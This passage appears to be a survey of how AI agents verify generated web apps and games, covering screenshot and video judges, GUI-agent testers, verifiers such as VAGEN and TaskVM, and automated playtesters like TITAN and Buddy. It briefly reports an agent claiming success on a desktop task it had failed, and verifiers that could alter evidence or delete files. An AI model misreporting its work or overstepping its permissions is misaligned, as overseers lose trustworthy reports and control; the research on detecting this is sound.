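| Model | Any anomaly | Clipping | Clipping, with context and examples |
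|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82 / 39 | 91 / 42 | 94 / 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 / 43 | 54 / 22 | 26 / 8 |
| Gemma 4 | 86 / 64 | 85 / 44 | 18 / 2 |
| Ministral 3 | 84 / 49 | 97 / 97 | 98 / 97 |

The specific question clearly helped Gemma 4, which caught almost as many faults with a third fewer false alarms. It made GPT-5.5 more cautious and led Ministral 3 to flag nearly everything. Asking the models to describe the scene before deciding didn't help consistently either. It lowered GPT-5.5's recall to 39 percent and raised Gemini's to 92 percent.

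Models do better when they are told where to look or what to look for. In ScreenProof, leading models could name the defect inside a red box in 41 to 59 of 70 cases, although they often missed defects on unmarked screens. The two tests use different items, so the comparison is rough. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written description of each bug and asked it to pick the keyframe that showed it. Its first choice was right for 169 of the 247 bug videos, much better than its 46 percent on the open question, although the tasks differed. Its answers also varied between runs. In three identical runs on 350 videos, some without a visible bug, GPT-4o was right every time on 183, wrong every time on 94, and right only some of the time on the other 73.

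An agent that asks only specific questions will miss faults it didn't think to ask about. It could add one open question to the specific ones it draws from the request, and treat the answer as a lead to investigate. Since the same wording affects models so differently, the agent should also test its judge first. It can break a few good screens on purpose, for example by deleting a coin or drawing a ledge thirty pixels too far left, then count how many of these the judge catches and how many untouched screens it flags.

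### What still images miss and video adds

A frame from the middle of a jump looks the same whether the character left the ground at once or half a second after the key press. A screenshot also doesn't reveal a dead button like the one in the shop, or that a note-taking app displaying "Saved" has stored the wrong text. Lu and colleagues found similar limits with flickering lights, rewards that failed to update and low frame rates. Even an on-screen frame-rate counter may not help, because 90 frames a second is a fault only if the game should run at 120.

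Unlike a screenshot, a video shows the order and duration of events, so it can reveal the fall through the ledge in the platform game. In *TempGlitch*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues distinguish glitches visible in one frame from those that appear only as changes across frames.

However, the judge has to use the order of the images. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) gave five small open models sequences of four to eight images. They replaced one image with random noise in some sequences and swapped two neighbouring images in others. The best score for detecting noise was 99.6 percent. The best score for detecting a swap was 57.4 percent, where guessing would give 50 and people scored between 75 and 92 on a sample of the same sequences. Larger models may do better, and the study didn't test any of the leading commercial ones.

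Stronger models also have trouble finding the moment something goes wrong. In a VideoGameQA-Bench task with 50-second clips, GPT-4.1 reported a glitch in 72 of 100 videos but placed it within five seconds of the right moment in only 19. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) likewise finds that strong models do poorly when they must describe glitches in their own words and say when they occur.

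Even a perfect judge of video would miss some faults. It can't tell that a jump came late unless the recording also marks when the player pressed the key, and it can't tell that a button doesn't work if nobody clicks it. To check whether the note-taking app stored the right text, a checker has to close the note, open it again and read it.

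## Operating the finished application to check it

A *GUI agent* operates a graphical interface through screenshots, clicks and key presses, so it can produce evidence that no existing screenshot contains. Generated web pages need this kind of check. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) tested six models and found a pronounced gap between how closely their pages resembled the target and how correctly the pages behaved. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) found a similar gap on 201 scientific web applications, which usually compiled and looked complete but often responded badly when used.

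### One check, step by step

Take the note-taking app that displays "Saved" but has stored the wrong text. Suppose the request said "I can edit a note and my changes are kept", and the app writes the old text to storage after every edit. A GUI agent can catch this as follows:

1. It turns the requirement into an operation and an expected result. Here the operation is to change "milk" to "oat milk" in the shopping note and save it, and the note should still read "oat milk" after a reload.
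2. It launches a clean copy of the app with known notes in it, in a fresh browser session, so that nothing left over from an earlier test can affect this one.
3. It opens the note and confirms that it says "milk". If the note already said "oat milk", the test could pass without any edit.
4. It clicks, types and saves through the visible interface.
5. It looks at the result. The note reads "oat milk" and the app displays "Saved", so the faulty app is still passing.
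6. It reloads the page, which makes the app fetch the note from storage again. The note says "milk".
7. It returns a verdict with the list of actions and the screenshots from before the edit, after it and after the reload.

Step 6 depends on where the app keeps its data. Many small web apps store it in the browser, so if the agent opens a fresh session instead of reloading the page, the data disappears and a correct app fails the check. If the agent only clicks on another note and back, the page may show the new text from memory, and the faulty app passes.

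Tests that pair an operation with an expected result come from *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which has 647 of them for 101 website requests. A GUI agent carries out each test and answers yes, partial or no. If it runs out of steps, the harness still makes it choose an answer, so a "no" may only mean that the agent didn't finish the test. A fourth answer, "could not complete the test", would help a builder that acts on these verdicts.

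### When a script is enough

A scripted browser test performs a fixed series of actions and compares the result with a fixed expectation. This is enough when the actions and the correct result are both known in advance. An agent that has just built the note-taking app knows how its code labels the Save button, so it can write the check above as a script and run it after every change.

An agent has to choose its own actions when a test must work on a page nobody has seen yet. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) points out that FrontendBench, an earlier benchmark, put the internal names of page elements into its requests so that scripts could find those elements, though real users wouldn't include such names. A GUI agent doesn't need them because it can look for whatever serves as a Save button.

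Scripts can also reject correct work that takes an unexpected form. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, reviewed script verdicts on an agent's attempts at 361 desktop tasks. They found no false passes, but 34 of the rejected attempts, about a fifth, had succeeded. In one task, the agent had to rename a photo after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but rejected the agent's choice, "Mount Huashan.jpg".

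GUI agents have trouble with some kinds of input. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents extend 32 web applications through ten successive requests each, and used a GUI agent to test the results. After inspecting about 200 test runs, the team ruled out tests that needed hovering, dragging, sliders or keyboard navigation. A script can send most of these inputs directly, so a coding agent may still need one to test a planner with draggable cards. GUI agents are also slow. Running about 1,600 checks one after another on a single machine took 20 hours, or about 45 seconds each. A coding agent could have the GUI agent find a sequence of actions that works, then save it as a script for later runs.

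### When the screen doesn't show the answer

A program is *partially observable* if the screen doesn't show all of the state that matters. Cui and colleagues give an example from the Ubuntu desktop. A user asks an agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb". The agent opens a menu, finds the switch off and tries to click it. The menu closes, perhaps because it timed out or the click missed. The next screenshot shows only the desktop, not the switch, but the agent reports success.

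The final screenshot doesn't show whether the setting changed, so a judge limited to the record must either believe the agent or guess. VAGEN, the verifier that Cui and colleagues built, first looked back at the earlier screenshots and found the switch off in one and not visible in the next. It then took a fresh screenshot and noticed a software-update notification still on the desktop, which was suspicious but not conclusive. It opened the wrong menu, closed it with the Escape key, and then clicked the clock at the top of the screen, which opened the right one. The switch was still off. After confirming this with shell commands, VAGEN reported failure with high confidence.

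VAGEN starts from a cleaned-up record. A language model reduces each of the first agent's steps to what was on the screen and what the agent did, and drops its plans and reasoning, which may be wrong. The verifier then works through three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It judges from the summary and the final screenshot alone.
2. If those don't settle the matter, it asks for particular earlier screenshots.
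3. If it still can't tell, it investigates the computer itself, by running shell commands or Python code or by operating the interface.

Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with six judges that only read the record, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used human review to correct the scripts' verdicts. When the agent doing the tasks also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN was right on 92.9 percent of attempts and the six judges on 73.8 to 84.7 percent. ProRe, an earlier verifier that also interacts with the computer, was right on 87.3 percent. Of the attempts that VAGEN accepted, 6 percent had failed, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the six judges. When a weaker agent did the tasks, VAGEN was right on 93.4 percent of attempts and the six judges on 79.8 to 86.7 percent.

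Much of the gain came from operating the interface. Measured against the uncorrected script verdicts, VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1 percent. It fell to 79.4 percent without control of the interface, but only to 82.0 percent without shell and Python. Judges that depend on the record also tend to get worse as the record grows. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that two such judges agreed with people significantly less on longer records. By contrast, VAGEN's accuracy stayed stable when Cui and colleagues let the first agent take more steps.

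These tasks used mature software, in which a switch that looks off is almost certainly off. An agent checking an application it has just built can't assume that, because the switch itself may be faulty. If the agent wrote its own "Do Not Disturb" feature, it should turn the switch on, trigger a notification and see whether it appears.

### Checking what should have stayed the same

A check can confirm the requested change and miss damage elsewhere. Suppose a user asks an agent to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight that the user has already booked must not. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe such a task by three sets of facts: the values the user wants, the values the agent must preserve, and the values now visible in the applications. The task is complete only if

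observed ⊨ desired and observed ⊨ preserved

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Moving the briefing correctly while changing the flight therefore counts as failure.

The paper's system, TaskVM, enforces this in three ways. It requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, because otherwise an agent could get credit for a value that was already there. It checks the protected values against fresh screenshots. And it leaves the decision to a separate verifier that doesn't share the agent's prompts or reasoning.

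Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks in simulated applications and scored the results with a program that could read the applications' real data. TaskVM met every requirement on 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. A gap of three or four tasks could easily be chance. TaskVM also met a higher average share of the requirements, 87 percent against 76 and 74. The other two agents' failures suggest that TaskVM's checks address real problems. The direct agent often stopped before a web page had finished saving, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring form fields when it changed its plan.

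The whole run took about 2.2 times as long as it did with the direct agent, but some of the extra time went to translating screens into task data and to other parts of the system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the separate verifier. The verifier ran on the same model as the other roles, GPT-5.6-sol, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the roles doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

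Visible evidence has limits too. A booking page may show a new date even though the airline's system never processed the change. Screenshots can miss notifications that vanish within a second. The preservation check covers only the facts that somebody listed, so an agent building an application should list, for each test, a few records that the test should leave unchanged.

### How often GUI agents agree with people

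GUI agents agree with people on most individual tests of generated websites. Lu and colleagues found that their agent's verdicts matched those of human testers 90.3, 86.1 and 94.4 percent of the time on websites built by three models. But the websites failed most of the tests, so a checker that always answered "no" would have matched people on 58 to 70 percent of the tests. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) reports that people judged 89 to 93 percent of its GUI-agent scores accurate, but they saw each score before judging it, which may have swayed them.

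Nukrai and colleagues hid the verdicts from their human judges and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 300 randomly chosen checks, split equally between new features, links between features and earlier features, the agent agreed exactly with people on 87.7 percent. Its mistakes were unevenly distributed:

| Human verdict | Checks | Agent gave a full pass | Agent gave a partial pass | Agent gave a fail |
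|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 212 | 204 | 4 | 4 |
| Partial | 26 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Fail | 62 | 7 | 7 | 48 |

The agent withheld a full pass from only 4 percent of the checks that people passed. It gave a full pass to 17 of the 88 checks (19 percent) that people marked as failed or partial. A builder working alone and relying on these results would have accepted about one in five unfinished or broken features as complete.

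Agreement was 95.0 percent on the 261 checks that people could settle from the agent's screenshots and recorded actions, but only 38.5 percent on the other 39, for which people had to open the application themselves. Those 39 were the ambiguous cases and included all the navigation errors that the reviewers found. A harness could therefore send a check for a second examination whenever the saved evidence doesn't settle the verdict.

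Scores also depend on which model does the testing. Nukrai and colleagues scored eight coding agents again with three other models as the tester. The order of the agents hardly changed, but their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.58 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.46 with Qwen3.5. This variation is a bigger problem for an agent that must decide whether its own page is good enough than for a benchmark that ranks agents.

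Agreement is lower when a system must judge which of two whole websites is better. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected expert preferences on 654 pairs, with ties allowed. A system that planned tests, ran them with the GUI agent UI-TARS-1.5 and summarised the results agreed with the experts on 60.6 percent of pairs. Models that scored each site from its code, in some cases with a screenshot, reached between 45.0 and 63.9 percent, so operating the sites gave no clear advantage. The best model that compared two sites side by side reached 70.3 percent, and people reached 84.6 percent. *WebCraftBench* (2026), which explores each application systematically and scores it on what happens when it runs, reports 85.3 percent agreement with human preferences, though on different websites.

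Li and colleagues also ran 502 narrower tests of whether a page could do a particular thing. UI-TARS-1.5, a GUI agent, and GPT-4.1, which read only the code, were each right 75.1 percent of the time, but they made different mistakes. The reported scores imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly passed about 44 percent of the tasks that the page couldn't do, compared with 19 percent for UI-TARS-1.5. GPT-4.1 could find the relevant code but couldn't see whether it worked. UI-TARS-1.5 wrongly failed 30 percent of the tasks that the page could do, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4.1, often because it couldn't navigate the page. Both models date from 2025, and newer GUI agents probably get lost less often.

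Some disagreements came from reading the requirement too literally. One requirement was for a row of stars to grade "Demonstration", and the page had one labelled "Presentation". The instructions were to accept equivalent features. A person accepted the row, but the language model and the GUI agent both rejected it.

Vague requests make an application harder to check, because the checker must decide what the user meant. In Lei, Che and colleagues' *WebCompass* (2026), a language model expands each short request into a design document covering content, interaction and appearance before any site is built. An agent then opens each generated site in a real browser, explores it and writes further tests as it goes. The document gives the tests a definite reference, but if it contains a wrong guess about what the user meant, the sites are judged against that guess.

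### When the check changes the work

Operating an application can alter it. In the "Do Not Disturb" case, a stray click by the verifier would have turned the setting on, and the menu would then have shown the task as done. A checker can also cause false alarms. If it leaves a note called "test" in the app, a later check that expects five notes will find six, and the builder may look for a fault in the code that counts them. If nobody removes the note, the user receives it with the finished app.

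Cui and colleagues tried a read-only mode, in which the verifier may inspect files and pages but may not create, delete or change anything that matters to the verdict. They could then run several verifications in a row on one machine, without restoring it each time, and take a majority vote. VAGEN did only slightly worse without the restriction, which suggests that it rarely damaged the evidence. But the restriction relied on an instruction and a second model's judgement, so the verifier could still write to the machine. Cui and colleagues recommend running such verifiers in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions, because a verifier might delete files, change settings or expose private data.

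An agent can't check whether a Save button works without saving something, so it needs a copy of the application with its own database, which it should discard after the test. The copy should contain realistic data, since some faults appear only when the database already holds hundreds of notes or when a name contains an apostrophe. It should also have substitutes for anything that reaches the outside world. When testing an order form, for example, the agent can send the confirmation to a local mailbox that records messages without delivering them, and can use a payment service's test mode.

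Cleaning up after a test is a poor substitute for testing on a separate copy. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of action: those the agent can fully reverse, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form; those it can only compensate for, such as sending a message and then a cancellation; and those it can't undo, such as completing a payment. Even deleting a test note relies on the app's delete function, which might remove the wrong note, or hide the note from the list but leave it in storage. Some actions that seem harmless also write data, as when opening a message marks it as read.

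## Automated playtesting and setting game states directly

A GUI agent can check the note-taking app quickly because every screen is a few clicks from the first. In a game, the state that needs checking may come after an hour of play. If a fault makes the final boss immune to every weapon, a checker can find it by *playtesting*, which means playing a game to find faults or judge how it plays. It can also use *state injection*, which means setting the running game directly to a chosen state, such as the boss fight.

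### Bots that explored but could rarely judge

The simplest automated playtesters are scripts that perform a fixed series of player actions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* that someone has to write a script for each task and that game updates often break it. Search methods need less preparation. They try many possible continuations and spend more time on the promising ones.

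*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Wuji, a system from 2019, rewarded its agents for making progress in a game and for reaching states they hadn't seen. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at the publisher Electronic Arts introduced learning agents meant to cover more of a game's levels. Agents rewarded for reaching new states should get further into a game than the random action sequences of stateful property-based testing.

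But such a reward doesn't depend on whether the game behaves correctly. In the broken platform game, an agent rewarded for novelty might well learn to fall through ledges, because the space under the level is new to it. The software around these agents could recognise a crash or a character that had stopped making progress, but usually little else.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt Wuji and ran it on 20 tasks from two commercial online role-playing games. It visited about 55 percent of the known states, while three professional testers, who concentrated on finishing each task, visited about 34 percent. But in the breakdown by type, every fault Wuji found was a crash.

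### TITAN

Wang and colleagues' own system, TITAN, replaces the trained agent with a language model, in their tests GPT-4o. It has four parts:

- **Perception** turns the game's state into a short description. Health below 20 percent becomes "low", for example, and most information about other players disappears.
- **Action selection** recommends about five sensible actions, using experts' rules and the game's documentation. If a quest names a character, it suggests going to that character.
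- **Reflection** starts after 20 actions without progress. The model receives a summary of what it has tried, and must say what went wrong, what to try next and whether the cause is probably a bug.
- **Diagnosis** reports crashes, tasks that stay stuck, and actions that take much longer than usual.

TITAN completed 95 percent of its task attempts, compared with 82 percent for Wuji and 100 percent for the testers. It found 15 bugs, while the best other automated method found nine or ten, depending on which of the paper's two tallies is right. Eleven of TITAN's 15 were crashes, two were hangs and two were errors in game logic. In one logic error, a quest to defeat six enemies sometimes moved on after five. TITAN also found that the character could pass through walls and floors into a void, because a missing file had stopped the collision data from loading.

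Wang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 30 percent and blame most of it on errors in translating the game's state into text. A player may also get stuck either because a quest is impossible or because it hasn't worked out the solution, so weaker players report more quests as impossible. Models newer than GPT-4o should get stuck less often.

### Buddy: playing through the game's state

In November 2026, Maniar and Banatt of the game studio Riot Games described Buddy, a playtester that needs no training and no walkthrough, in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*. Buddy connects an existing agent harness, such as OpenAI's Codex, to tools inside the game. The test game, Dogwood, is an unpublished 3D role-playing game, so its solutions can't have been in any model's training data.

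The tools work with the game's state instead of pixels and key presses. When the agent calls the tool for talking to a character, code inside the game finds the character, walks the player there and opens the conversation. The tool then returns the outcome and the new state. If a wall blocks the way, the agent learns that the player hasn't arrived and can try another route. It can also write short programs that combine tools, such as one that visits every likely location until a certain enemy appears. Screenshots are optional, and the agent usually requests one when it gets stuck.

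In 12 of 14 runs, agents told only to "win the game" reached all 18 quest milestones that the researchers tracked. The median cost with gpt-5.6-luna, a small model, was 69 cents. But the player was invincible in these runs and won every fight instantly. In a separate run with normal turn-based combat, GPT-6 Astra escaped from a group of bandits with 5 of its 110 health points left. It went back to the castle, bought a helmet, hired two allies and beat the bandits on its second attempt. It finished the story after 39 minutes.

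When something looks wrong, the agent files a bug ticket stating what it expected, what it observed and whether the problem stops it from continuing. The tool adds the player's position, the state of the quest, the time and the latest screenshot, so developers get some evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Many tickets concerned places where the player got stuck. In one run the player got wedged between a cart and a rock, but the agent freed it and continued the quest.

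### Replaying a successful run without a model

After a successful run, a separate coding agent turns the record into a script that can repeat the run on later versions of the game. The script is a *hierarchical task network*, a tree of tasks and subtasks. Each task has a completion condition and one or more methods, each with its own preconditions. For example, a task called "have the key" might end when the key is in the inventory, with one method for picking it up and another for buying it.

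After every action, the script reads the game's state and goes to the first unfinished task. If it can't yet observe whether a condition is met, it treats the condition as unknown and doesn't mark the task as finished. The coding agent runs each draft of the script, repairs the task where the script stops and tries again until the script completes the objective. One finished script played the entire game in 7.6 minutes without calling a model.

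A recording of key presses would fail if a character stood somewhere else. Some early drafts of the scripts had the same weakness because they used recorded coordinates for characters who move. Maniar and Banatt fixed these errors in the repair step but give no figures for how often finished scripts break when the game changes.

A replay also checks much less than the original run did. It confirms that the player can still complete the quest but leaves out the exploration and the screenshots. If an update left a shopkeeper floating above the ground, the replay would pass as long as the player could still buy from her.

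### Planted faults in 48 quests

To measure how well Buddy finds bugs, Maniar and Banatt built BugGym, a set of 48 quests. Each quest has a clean version and a version with one planted fault, so each model gets 96 trials. Thirty-seven of the faults break the game's mechanics or progress, such as an objective that never appears or a quest item that the player can destroy. The other 11 are design problems, such as misleading directions or a quest log that spoils a twist.

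The agent learns only who gives the quest and where to start. It can't see the source code or the list of faults. Afterwards another model, gpt-6.1 Sol, judges each ticket with access to the list, the code and the record of the run. It can also accept a ticket about a real fault that nobody planted.

| Player | Planted faults found (of 48) | Tickets | Tickets judged false | Unplanted faults found |
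|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 36 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 74 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 67 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 56 | 6 | 10 |

The judge accepted 98.5 percent of Astra's tickets and 89.3 percent of Argon's. Luna and Sol had 30 minutes per trial while Astra and Argon had 45, which may explain part of the difference in faults found. Missed faults include those the agent never reached, so the results don't show whether the best models overlooked the other 17 or didn't get to them.

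These players raised far fewer false alarms than the models that judged single screenshots. One likely reason is that a player can test a suspicion, for example by trying the same door again or reading the quest log. As with the screenshot judges, though, most tickets could be false if few quests were faulty. Argon filed six false tickets in 96 trials, a rate that would produce about 60 in 1,000 quests. Astra filed none, but with only 96 trials, its true rate could still be about 3 percent.

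### What Buddy doesn't test

Buddy chooses a line of dialogue by its number in the game's state. If a player can't click that line because an invisible layer covers it, as in the online shop, Buddy will continue the conversation without detecting the problem. Maniar and Banatt accept this limitation in exchange for lower cost and higher speed. Their harness could operate the mouse and keyboard, but they turned this off for these runs.

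The same gap would affect the platform game. If its builder wrote a "jump" tool that calls the game's jump function, the tool would expose the fall through the ledge, because the character would end up in the wrong place. It wouldn't reveal a jump key that does nothing, a delayed jump or a missing jump sound. Dogwood's fights are turn-based, so the results are weak evidence about games that depend on quick reactions.

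The verdicts on tickets have limits too. The judge reads saved evidence and code but never replays the game, so it can't resolve a doubt by testing it. It also judged tickets written by the same model it runs on and by two other OpenAI models, which might share its mistakes. Maniar and Banatt don't report how often people agree with its verdicts. That agreement matters most for design problems, because whether a clue gives away too much is partly a matter of taste.

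### Starting the game in a chosen state

Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *GameGen-Verifier*, avoid long play by splitting a game's specification into small claims and testing each from its own starting state. They write a claim in the form that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about programs:

{P} a {Q}

Here P is a *precondition*, a is a short series of player actions, and Q is a *postcondition*. If the game starts in a state that satisfies P and the player performs the actions in a, the result must satisfy Q.

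Suppose a specification says that a blow from the legendary sword takes 40 points off the dragon's health in the second phase of the boss fight. The verifier can check this as follows:

1. An agent turns the sentence into a claim with a precondition, an action and a postcondition.
2. It reads the game's code to find out which variables control the fight.
3. It starts a fresh copy of the game and injects the state. In Jia and colleagues' own boss-fight example, this puts a dragon in the arena at position (500, 300) and the player at (480, 350), with 100 health and the sword. It also sets the quest to the boss stage and the fight to phase 2.
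4. It presses the attack key once and waits for the blow to land.
5. It compares the dragon's health before and after. A multimodal model judges anything that shows only in the picture.

The method checks each claim in its own copy of the game, so many checks can run at once without affecting each other. It needs access to the source code and a way to change variables while the game runs. Jia and colleagues tested only browser games, which usually allow this. The engines Godot, Unity and Unreal have commands that could do the same.

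Testers need to choose the injected state carefully. In the platform game, one of the builder's original tests injected the character into the air above a ledge and confirmed that it landed. The test missed the fault because the collision switch was still on. Turning the switch off as well would make a correct game fail the test. A correct game turns collisions back on when the character starts to fall, so a character injected in mid-fall with the switch off would miss that step and drop through the ledge. The test should instead place the character on the ledge and press the jump key, so that the game's own code sets the switch.

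### What 92 percent agreement means

Jia and colleagues tested their verifier on 100 browser games that Claude Code had built from written specifications. Three experts played each game and marked the requirements it failed, with disagreements settled by majority vote. When the verifier ran on Codex with GPT-5.4, it agreed with the experts on 92.2 percent of requirements. An agent that had to play the game and work through a checklist agreed on 58.8 percent. The verifier took 443 seconds on average, and the playing agent took 7,356. Running checks in parallel accounts for some of that difference, so the saving in computation may be smaller.

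The 92.2 percent is less impressive than it looks, because most requirements were correct anyway. The paper doesn't give the share that were correct, but its other figures imply it. *Recall*, the share of correct requirements that the verifier passed, was 1.000. *Precision*, the share of passed requirements that were correct, was 0.912. (For the judges of screenshots, both terms referred to faults.)

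- With a recall of 1.000, the verifier failed no correct requirement. All its disagreements with people, 1 − 0.922 = 7.8 percent of requirements, were therefore faulty ones that it passed.
- With a precision of 0.912, those 7.8 percent made up 8.8 percent of everything it passed. It must have passed 0.078 / 0.088 = 88.6 percent of requirements.
- Correct requirements were then 88.6 − 7.8 = 80.8 percent of the total, and faulty ones 19.2 percent.
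- The verifier caught 19.2 − 7.8 = 11.4 percent of the total, which is 59 percent of the faulty requirements.

For every 1,000 requirements, that gives:

| Experts' verdict | Verifier passed | Verifier failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (808) | 808 | 0 |
| Faulty (192) | 78 | 114 |

A checker that passed everything would have agreed with people about 81 percent of the time. The results with Claude Opus 4.6 also imply that about 81 percent of the requirements were correct, and that checking with this model caught 49 percent of the faulty ones. The results with a third model, Kimi 2.6, imply that 87 percent were correct, even though the games and the experts' verdicts were the same, so all these estimates are approximate.

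The scoring rule explains much of this pattern. If a claim fails, the verifier fails the requirement it came from and any others that depend on it. It passes everything else, including requirements that no claim tested. The playing agent could answer "unverified", but the scoring counted that as a disagreement with people. So part of the gap between 92.2 and 58.8 percent comes from how each method handled requirements it hadn't tested.

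An agent working alone could more safely rely on the playing agent's passes than on the verifier's. About 3 percent of the requirements the playing agent passed were faulty, compared with about 9 percent of those the verifier passed. The experts' verdicts had a similar default. The experts marked only the failures they saw, so a requirement that none of them reached in play counted as correct.

### States that no player can reach

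A checker may also inject a state that play never produces. If the door to the boss's arena never opens, every check of the boss fight can pass even though nobody can finish the game. A checker might also give the player two swords in a game that allows only one, and then report a fault that no player could encounter.

*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having each game played normally first. The benchmark has 100 long design documents, from which agents build 2D browser games. For each game, a coding agent writes a bot, a program that reads the game's state and uses ordinary conditions and loops to choose the next key press or click. A bot for the platform game might walk right, jump whenever it is near the edge of a ledge, and record the character's height after each landing.

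The bot first tries to complete the game from the beginning, using only a player's inputs. If this leaves a rule untested, the test injects a state that meets the rule's preconditions, and the bot continues with normal inputs. The injected state may set up the situation but may not include the result that the rule should produce. The record marks every injection, and a separate model compares the recorded events with the rule. If the evidence is missing, the rule stays unverified and earns no credit.

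In a controlled test on 86 rules from 50 games, one round of normal play determined whether 40.5 percent of the rules were satisfied or violated. A second round of normal play raised this only to 41.0 percent, while a round with injected states raised it to 48.5 percent, still leaving about half the rules without a verdict.

Play and code inspection often disagreed. Of the rules that a model reading the code had given full marks, 76.8 percent held in play, as did 25.7 percent of those it had given no marks. In the card game *Siege Deck 2D*, the code for the deck limit got full marks, but a bot collected a reward without giving up a card, even though the rule required it to give one up.

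Lee and colleagues also estimated how often a rule works alone but depends on something broken. Across 100 games built by GPT-5.6-Sol, an average of 72.4 percent of connected rules passed when a model read the code for each one separately. Only 22.7 percent passed together with every rule they depended on. The connections are possible prerequisites, so this gap doesn't prove that players couldn't reach the other rules. But it suggests that testing rules one at a time can make a game look much more complete than it is.

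### What it costs to play

An agent that plays a game directly needs a model for every decision, whereas a bot written as code needs one mainly when the model writes the code. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ten games. Codex playing directly covered 83.9 percent of the games' functions and used about a million tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) per game. Programs written by Codex covered 80.4 percent and used about 201,000 tokens per game. When Codex could also read notes from earlier play, its programs covered 83.9 percent and used about 235,000.

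Fixed recordings of inputs covered 82.1 percent of functions with only 24,000 tokens, but they reached 64 percent of the games' milestones, compared with 76 percent for direct play and for programs with notes. An agent could therefore replay recordings after every small change, and save direct play for new features and for places where its bots get stuck. An agent can also play directly through the screen, as in Play2Code, where a GUI agent plays the game and reports what to fix.

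### Adapters for games without test hooks

Bots and state injection both need a connection to the game's variables. Lee and colleagues require every game to provide one. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) doesn't, so that agents can build 3D browser games from an empty folder in any way they like. Instead, it adds a thin *adapter* to each finished game that can read or set the game's own state but contains no game rules.

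A model first uses only the specification to list the moments a player should meet, such as entering the main scene or reaching the results screen. A second agent then plays the game and records a short burst of frames at each moment. It uses ordinary inputs where it can and the adapter where it can't, and labels each recording "natural" or "assisted" accordingly. An assisted recording shows what the game is like at that moment, but not that a player can get there.

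Bai and colleagues are stricter when they test whether the rules work. Those tests may read the game's state but not change it, so they must reach every precondition through the game's own operations. An agent could similarly report whether the boss fight works separately from whether the player can reach it, because a successful test from an injected state is evidence only that the fight works.

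### Difficulty

Agents that play a game can show whether a level can be completed, how long it takes and how many attempts it needs. They can also expose balance errors. One kind of planted fault in BugGym lowers the chance that an enemy drops a quest item from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. The player would then need an average of 200 fights to get the item instead of two, and an agent can notice that without knowing what people enjoy.

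A bot's success doesn't show how hard a game feels to a person. Buddy reads exact health values and has no time limit between turns. In the platform game, suppose the player can cross a gap only by pressing the jump key within a specific three-frame window, which lasts a twentieth of a second at 60 frames a second. A bot that reads the character's position can succeed every time, while most people would fail often. The bot can still measure the difficulty indirectly, by repeating the same run and pressing the key one frame later each time. If only three frames work, the builder knows that the jump demands precise timing.

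Agents can also imitate different styles of play. Maniar and Banatt told one agent to win through heroic conquest, and it finished the game by confronting the Goblin King. They told another to avoid unnecessary conflict, and it finished through diplomacy. Maniar and Banatt don't claim that such agents behave like real players, but comparing them could reveal that a game offers very little to someone who avoids fighting.

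### Enjoyment

Bai and colleagues compared several automatic scores with people's preferences. Four combinations of model and harness built games for the same tasks. People then played two games for the same task, without knowing which combination had built each, and voted for the better one. The preference score in the table is a combination's expected percentage of wins against an average opponent. A model judged presentation and playability from the recordings, scoring each from 0 to 100.

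| Builder | Tests of the rules | Presentation | Playability | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

Astra and Kimi K3 did equally well on tests of the rules, but people strongly preferred Astra's games. The presentation score reflected part of that difference, and the playability score reflected very little of it. Both scores put Kimi K3 well above GLM-5.3, while people slightly preferred GLM-5.3. That reversal could be noise, since Kimi K3 won 27 percent of its comparisons and GLM-5.3 won 31 percent. Bai and colleagues suggest that the scores miss something because the scoring model sees short, silent clips of key moments, while people play a whole session.

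Clips limit human judges too. Mao and colleagues asked 12 people to rate clips of 30 games, including how willing they would be to play each game. Such ratings can measure whether a game looks appealing, but viewers can't tell from a clip whether the jump feels sluggish or the third level is boring.

Playability ratings may be more useful for finding particular weaknesses. In 86 percent of the games that Bai and colleagues evaluated, the judge gave higher marks for making the next step clear than for responding clearly to the player's actions. About half of GLM-5.3's games scored below 3 out of 5 on response, which means players can't tell whether the game has registered their input.

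## Self-checking compared with a separate checker

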